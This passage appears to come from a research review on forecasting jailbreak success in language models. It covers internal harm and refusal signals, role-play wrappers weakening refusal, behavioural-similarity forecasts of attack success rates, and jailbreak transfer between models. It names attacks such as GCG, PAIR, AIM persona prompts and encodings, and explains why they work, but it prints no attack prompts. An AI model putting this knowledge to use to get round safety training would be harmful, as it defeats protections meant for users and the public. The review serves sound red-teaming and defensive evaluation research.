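This pattern does not hold for every model and attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC for outcomes was 0.163, but on Mistral 7B it was 0.491, almost exactly chance. Mistral complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers had little refusal left to overcome. Across seven stronger attacks on Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 for GCG to 0.48 for PAIR and for many-shot prompts. Of the 23 combinations the researchers count, none was significantly above chance and twelve were significantly below. However, the tests overlap, and the researchers estimate that they are equivalent to only about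 2.5 independent tests, so the count is weaker evidence than it appears.

Differences between wrappers also explain some of the reversal. Removing each wrapper's average score raised the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333, still clearly below chance. Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.507 when applied to the prompts instead of the answers. It is a separate model, so its assessment of harm may differ from the target's.

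The audit helps explain why Ball and colleagues found no clear pattern. Among the 95 requests that Llama refused in plain form, wrapped prompts with higher harmfulness scores were less likely to succeed (AUROC 0.254). The drop in score between the plain and wrapped versions was a much weaker predictor (AUROC 0.421). How harmful the wrapped prompt looks seems to matter more than how much the wrapper lowered its score.

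#### The same features trained on outcomes

The attention weights do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained new decision trees on the outcomes, with no request in both the training and test data, and the trees reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts. A baseline that used only each wrapper's success rate reached about 0.77, so the trees had learned more than how to identify the wrapper.

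With one wrapper left out of the training, the AUROC was still 0.875. This test was easier than that of Kirch and colleagues, whose results on unseen attacks look much worse. All five wrappers were short templates in ordinary English, whereas their 35 attacks included encodings, invented dialogues and optimised strings. On 350 prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, which were more varied than the wrappers, the AUROC fell to 0.725, and a model that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their probe transfers to other kinds of attack.

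The outcome-trained probe's results also depend on the judge. Qwen3-14B, used as a judge, confirmed only 14 of the 27 successes. With its labels, the probe's AUROC was 0.883, and the data were no longer enough to show that the probe carried information beyond the wrapper's success rate. The harmfulness score's ranking was reversed under both judges. No human checked the labels.

### Recognising harm without refusing

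*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) offers an explanation for the reversal. The researchers measured the internal signal of harm at two places in the same prompt, on the words of the request and on the formatting tokens just before the answer begins.

They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the average difference in activations between them. Let r be this difference for plain requests and d the difference when both are inside a role-play wrapper. The share of the signal that survives the wrapper is

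(d · r) / (r · r),

which is 1 if the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and 0 if none of it is left.

The four role-play wrappers cut average refusal rates from between 41% and 99% to between 0% and 10%, depending on the model and benchmark. In the later layers of the three models that still refused some wrapped requests, the researchers found:

| Where they measured | Wrapper removed the refusal | Model still refused |
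|---|---|---|
| Just before the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| On the request itself | 0.75–0.80 | not compared here |

When a role-play jailbreak worked, most of the harm signal remained on the request, but little remained where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. On this account, the model still distinguishes the harmful request from a harmless one, but that distinction has lost most of its influence on the answer.

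The audited harmfulness score is read at the last token of the prompt, where this study found the signal weakest in successful attacks, so successful attacks would score low. A score read from the words of the request might detect harm better but still predict outcomes no better than chance, because the signal there remains when the attack works. This link between the two studies is only plausible, since one measures attention weights and the other measures activations. Luo and colleagues likewise treat the separation of harm and compliance as a hypothesis.

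The role-play study also reports averages for groups of prompts and does not try to predict single outcomes. Its "removed" group includes any answer that was not a refusal, harmful or not. For three of the four models, the plain prompts had a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked. The fourth model, Gemma, had no system message with either kind of prompt and showed the same pattern.

Editing the activations provides evidence that the signal at the position just before the answer helps cause refusal. In the best settings, adding back the missing part of that signal restored refusal for every request tested. The edit was calculated from those same requests, so this result is probably too favourable. Related edits, tested on new requests, also increased refusal of harmless requests by 34 percentage points on Llama and 87 on Gemma, so the edited direction evidently controls refusal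 in general, not only refusal of harmful requests.

Other attacks show a similar separation. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that writes the first few words of the model's answer. A linear probe detected harm as strongly in prompts where the attack worked as in prompts the model refused. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety features in the middle layers stayed substantially active after an attack succeeded.

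Jailbreaks differ, however, in which internal signals they weaken. *HARC* (2026) tracked a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction while models processed three kinds of jailbreak. A persona prompt weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, PAIR lowered harmfulness while refusal stayed active, and an attack that disguises requests as code weakened both. A probe that learned from persona prompts to predict success from weak refusal would therefore miss successful PAIR attacks, which may partly explain why Kirch and colleagues' outcome probes did so badly on unseen attacks.

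### A correlation from thirty prompts

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, studied the connections between features instead of the features' strength. They graphed which internal features influenced which others in Llama 2 7B, once for a harmless prompt and once for an attack, and measured how much the strongest paths differed between the two graphs. This difference correlated with jailbreak success at r = 0.461.

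The sample was 30 pairs of prompts with only four successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.72. The other three graph measures showed no significant correlation. On 500 further pairs, where the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics, the two graphs had no paths in common and the measure was always zero. Switching off the three features that an attack had activated most strongly did not restore refusal in any of the four successful cases. These results justify a larger study, but they are far too little evidence for a forecast.

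### The three factors inside the model

Researchers have better internal measurements of safety training than of the other two factors, but these measurements cover at least two things, recognising harm and refusing. The three-factor formula combines both in a single term, even though a model could do well on one and badly on the other, and a jailbreak can succeed by weakening either.

There is less evidence for an internal measure of helpfulness pressure. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies attention heads that favour continuing the text and others that favour safety, and strengthening the safety heads while counteracting the others makes the model safer. These heads are the closest internal counterpart to competing objectives. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds a conflict between the two aims in reward models, which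 score answers during training but are not the models that attackers face. Nobody has shown that helpfulness measured on a prompt predicts whether that prompt will succeed. Even with such a measure, a regression could not separate the effects of helpfulness and the refusal signal if helpfulness always falls as the refusal signal rises, as it seemed to on Vicuna.

Prompt confusion has no established internal measure either, though the audit by Luo and colleagues contains a hint of one. When they encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, for example in Base64, the harmfulness score fell to chance on all five models tested. This is consistent with mismatched generalization, but models of this size may be unable to read the encoding. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 because the score could then detect the encoding itself, which a measure of confusion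 would have to avoid.

The signal just before the answer is the most promising predictor so far. Helpfulness pressure, prompt confusion and safety training could all change it, so it is probably closer to the logit on the left side of the formula than to any one term on the right. A developer could use it to forecast the outcomes of familiar attacks without generating any answers, but could not use it to predict how much a new kind of wrapper will weaken the signal. Outsiders cannot read the signal on closed models.

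## Predicting one model's weakness from how other models behave

Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, but they can send it some prompts and compare its answers with those of models that researchers have already attacked. If its answers resemble those of models with an attack success rate (ASR) of around 50%, its ASR is probably not far from 50%. Helm and colleagues used this idea to forecast ASR for models that nobody has fully tested.

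They call the pattern of similarities between models a behavioural geometry, and they estimate it in four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to every model, including the new one.
2. Convert each answer into a long list of numbers with an embedding model, a network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
3. For each pair of models, measure how far apart their answers to each prompt are, and combine these distances into one.
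4. Give each model a position in an eight-dimensional space, so that the distances between positions match the distances between answers as closely as possible.

The last step, multidimensional scaling, gives each model a position based on the distances between models, much like reconstructing a map from a table of distances between cities. A regression then predicts a model's ASR from its position. One version averages the known ASRs of the five nearest models.

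The same answers also give a direct estimate, which is the share of the prompts that succeeded on the new model. Helm and colleagues combine the two:

forecast = α × (share that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (prediction from position).

Suppose two of five prompts (40%) succeed on the new model, and the five nearest models average a 26% success rate. If α, the weight on the new model's own result, is 0.4, the forecast is 32%. The researchers chose α by testing different values on the models with known rates. It averaged 0.17 with one prompt and 0.84 with fifty, so the forecast relies most on the nearest models when few prompts have been tested.

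### Five prompts or fifty

The main test used random divisions of 79 models. The true rates came from 2,622 prompts, and the forecasts used between 1 and 100 of them. With five prompts, the combined forecast reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points compared with sampling alone. The reduction was 2.4 points with ten prompts and 0.3 points with fifty.

The advantage disappears because random sampling becomes more accurate with more prompts, while the prediction from position improves much less, since even a perfectly placed model can differ from its neighbours. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the standard error of a random sample is 22 points with five prompts and 7 with fifty. If the prediction from position is typically wrong by 15 points, independently of the sampling error, the best weighted average of the two is wrong by about 12 points with five prompts, 10 fewer than sampling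 alone. With fifty prompts it is wrong by 6.4 points, only 0.7 fewer than sampling alone.

Helm and colleagues also used the forecasts to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models. They scored this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.25 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The combined forecast scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with fifty. The paper emphasises the second figure because fifty prompts are 98% fewer than the full test. But sampling alone does almost as well with fifty prompts, so little of that saving comes from the geometry. The geometry clearly helps with five prompts, where position alone scored 0.67 and sampling alone scored 0.59.

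A simple item response model, which accounts for the difficulty of the sampled prompts, also provides some of the benefit. It beat position alone with ten or more prompts. Combining all three methods gave the lowest error of any method that used the sampled prompts. With five prompts, that error was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the item response model.

### What the predicted rate measures

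The prompts are the last messages of multi-turn attacks, each sent alone and answered once, so the predicted rate is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed when they adapt or try many times. The main judge, which looks for refusal phrases, gave an average success rate of 51%, while GPT-4o-mini gave 23% on a subset of the prompts. The two judges ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.87), so the forecasts are probably more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often attacks really succeed.

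The 2,622 prompts include 254 harmless ones, and the overall success rate appears to count answers to these. A model that answered every harmless prompt and refused the rest would then have a success rate of almost 10%.

Blocks by a provider's content filter also count as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a jailbreak success rate of 0%, mostly because of short content-filter responses, although Hughes and colleagues had jailbroken it on 41% of requests within 100 attempts. A model's position relative to other models therefore depends partly on its provider's filters.

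Answers to the harmless prompts alone predicted attack success rate about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues suggest that testers may be able to estimate a model's vulnerability without sending harmful prompts. However, these harmless prompts resemble harmful requests in wording or style, so overcautious models may refuse some of them. Answers to ordinary questions about cooking or grammar might predict it less well.

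### Leaving out whole families

With five or more prompts, the combined forecast predicted better than the average rate of known models from the same provider, under both judges. But because the models were split at random into known and new, a new model usually had close relatives among the known ones.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, tested the same method more strictly on ordinary benchmarks. They predicted each model family's scores using only the other families. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for two of the four benchmarks.

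| Questions sampled | Medicine, sampling | Medicine, position | Mathematics, sampling | Mathematics, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The method still works without models from the same family when the sample is very small. On mathematics, however, predicting from position was slightly less accurate than sampling with 16 questions and much less accurate with 64. These tests measure knowledge and skill, while refusal may depend more on each company's decisions. The jailbreak study did not leave out whole families, so its results may be too optimistic for the first model from a new developer.

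### One model with a hundred system prompts

Helm and colleagues repeated the jailbreak experiment on a single model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. Another model wrote the prompts to resemble real deployments, such as a specialist assistant or a service with explicit safety rules. Every configuration used the same weights, and so had the same safety training, but the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, a difference of 2.6 logits. A formula that represents resistance only by the strength of safety training would predict the same rate for all 100 configurations.

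The combined forecast again did better than sampling or position alone. Its scores for finding the most vulnerable quarter were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.86 with 5, 10 and 50 prompts. These are lower than the scores across different models, but the forecast is still useful to a company that deploys one model in many products and can't fully test each one.

Similar models also respond similarly to defences. The researchers put one example of a refusal before each prompt, choosing the best example separately for each of 23 models. Using the nearest model's example cut a new model's ASR by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 for an example from the same provider. Under GPT-4o-mini the difference was much smaller, 22.1 points against 21.2. The defence also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered from 73% to 41% on the models it was chosen for.

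### Will the same jailbreak work on another model?

A behavioural forecast gives one rate for a whole model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) instead tried to predict which individual prompts would transfer, meaning they work on a target model as well as the source model. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 requests and ran each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

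A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model is its average score over ten answers. The prompt counts as a success on the target model if the highest of its ten scores there is at least 0.5. For each pair of models, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well strength on one predicted success on the other, and averaged the results for the two directions.

The similarity of two models was measured from their activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. Within each model, a prompt's neighbours are the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Similarity is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If the two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5, which require more than two-thirds of the neighbours to match, were rare. The measure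 works for models of different sizes, but it requires access to the weights.

Jailbreak strength on one model predicted success on the other better when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so high similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The main text gives no correlation coefficient, and in a talk Angell (2026) called the relationship loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

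Model family could explain much of this. Models from the same family tend to have similar activations, and they probably also share training data and safety training methods. Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

### Making two models more alike

To test for causation, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more similar. They fine-tuned each student model on a teacher's answers to harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. In the largest of the three pairs, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

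After this training, the prompts that were strong on the student had higher average scores on the teacher. For the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, the average rose because different prompts now counted as strong on the student. The teacher never changed, so the paper is wrong to describe these prompts as becoming more effective on it.

In one example from the talk, the AIM role-play prompt worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant to AIM. Fewer AIM prompts would then count as strong on Qwen, so the remaining strong prompts would have a higher average score on Llama. Qwen's weaknesses would therefore predict Llama's better, even though no prompt had become more effective.

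Angell and colleagues also optimised new attacks on the students before and after the training. Attacks made on the trained students transferred better in all three pairs. The prompts themselves differed this time, so this is stronger evidence that the training affects transfer. But it doesn't isolate the effect of similar activations, because the student may also have learned the teacher's style or refusal patterns. The size of the effect for other models is very uncertain, since the test covered only three pairs and one type of optimised attack.

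### What similarity leaves unexplained

A listener at the talk objected that a model may represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training but refuse very different things. Angell accepted that one could construct such counterexamples. Biroli's two versions of Qwen2.5-7B could be one, since their typical per-attempt probabilities were 49% and 1.2%. The behavioural method has an advantage here, because comparing answers to harmful prompts should easily separate the two models.

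Transfer also depends on the type of attack. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks applied directly to a model's internal representations also failed to transfer, although they broke the language model they were made for.

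A 2026 paper listed by the Munich research centre MCML found that the transfer of optimised suffixes between models correlated strongly with how much the plain request activates the model's internal refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and how far it moves them in other directions. A single similarity score for two models does not include this information about the prompt.

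Prediction is easier between closely related models. *One Leak Away (2025)* used a probe to predict which jailbreaks would transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned version that was not in the probe's training data. Accuracy was about 75% for models derived from Llama 2 7B. Probes trained on outcomes did much worse on unseen attacks, so a familiar base model probably helps considerably.

Neither kind of similarity shows why a model is weak. If a new model resembles models with an ASR of 60%, the reason could be weak safety training, a permissive system prompt or the absence of a filter. The forecast would be the same in each case, so a developer would learn that the model needs attention but not what to change. The capability formula at least suggests a cause, although developers' safety efforts may explain much of its success.

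An attack success rate (ASR) estimated from other models is least reliable for a model unlike any of them. Helm, Johnson and Priebe proved that, with enough reference models, predicting a model's score from the nearest one is more accurate than testing the model on a given number of sampled questions. The proof assumes that models with similar answers have similar scores, and that as reference models are added, one will be close to any new model. A new kind of safety training may break both assumptions. An average of the nearest models' ASRs also can't fall outside the range of known rates, so it would overestimate the ASR of a model more resistant than all the reference models.

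A new attack causes a different problem, because its success rates on the reference models are not yet known. Researchers would have to run it on those models before using their rates to predict another model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted direct requests but not attacks, so a forecast of its vulnerability to attacks based on similar models' rates for direct requests would have been badly wrong.
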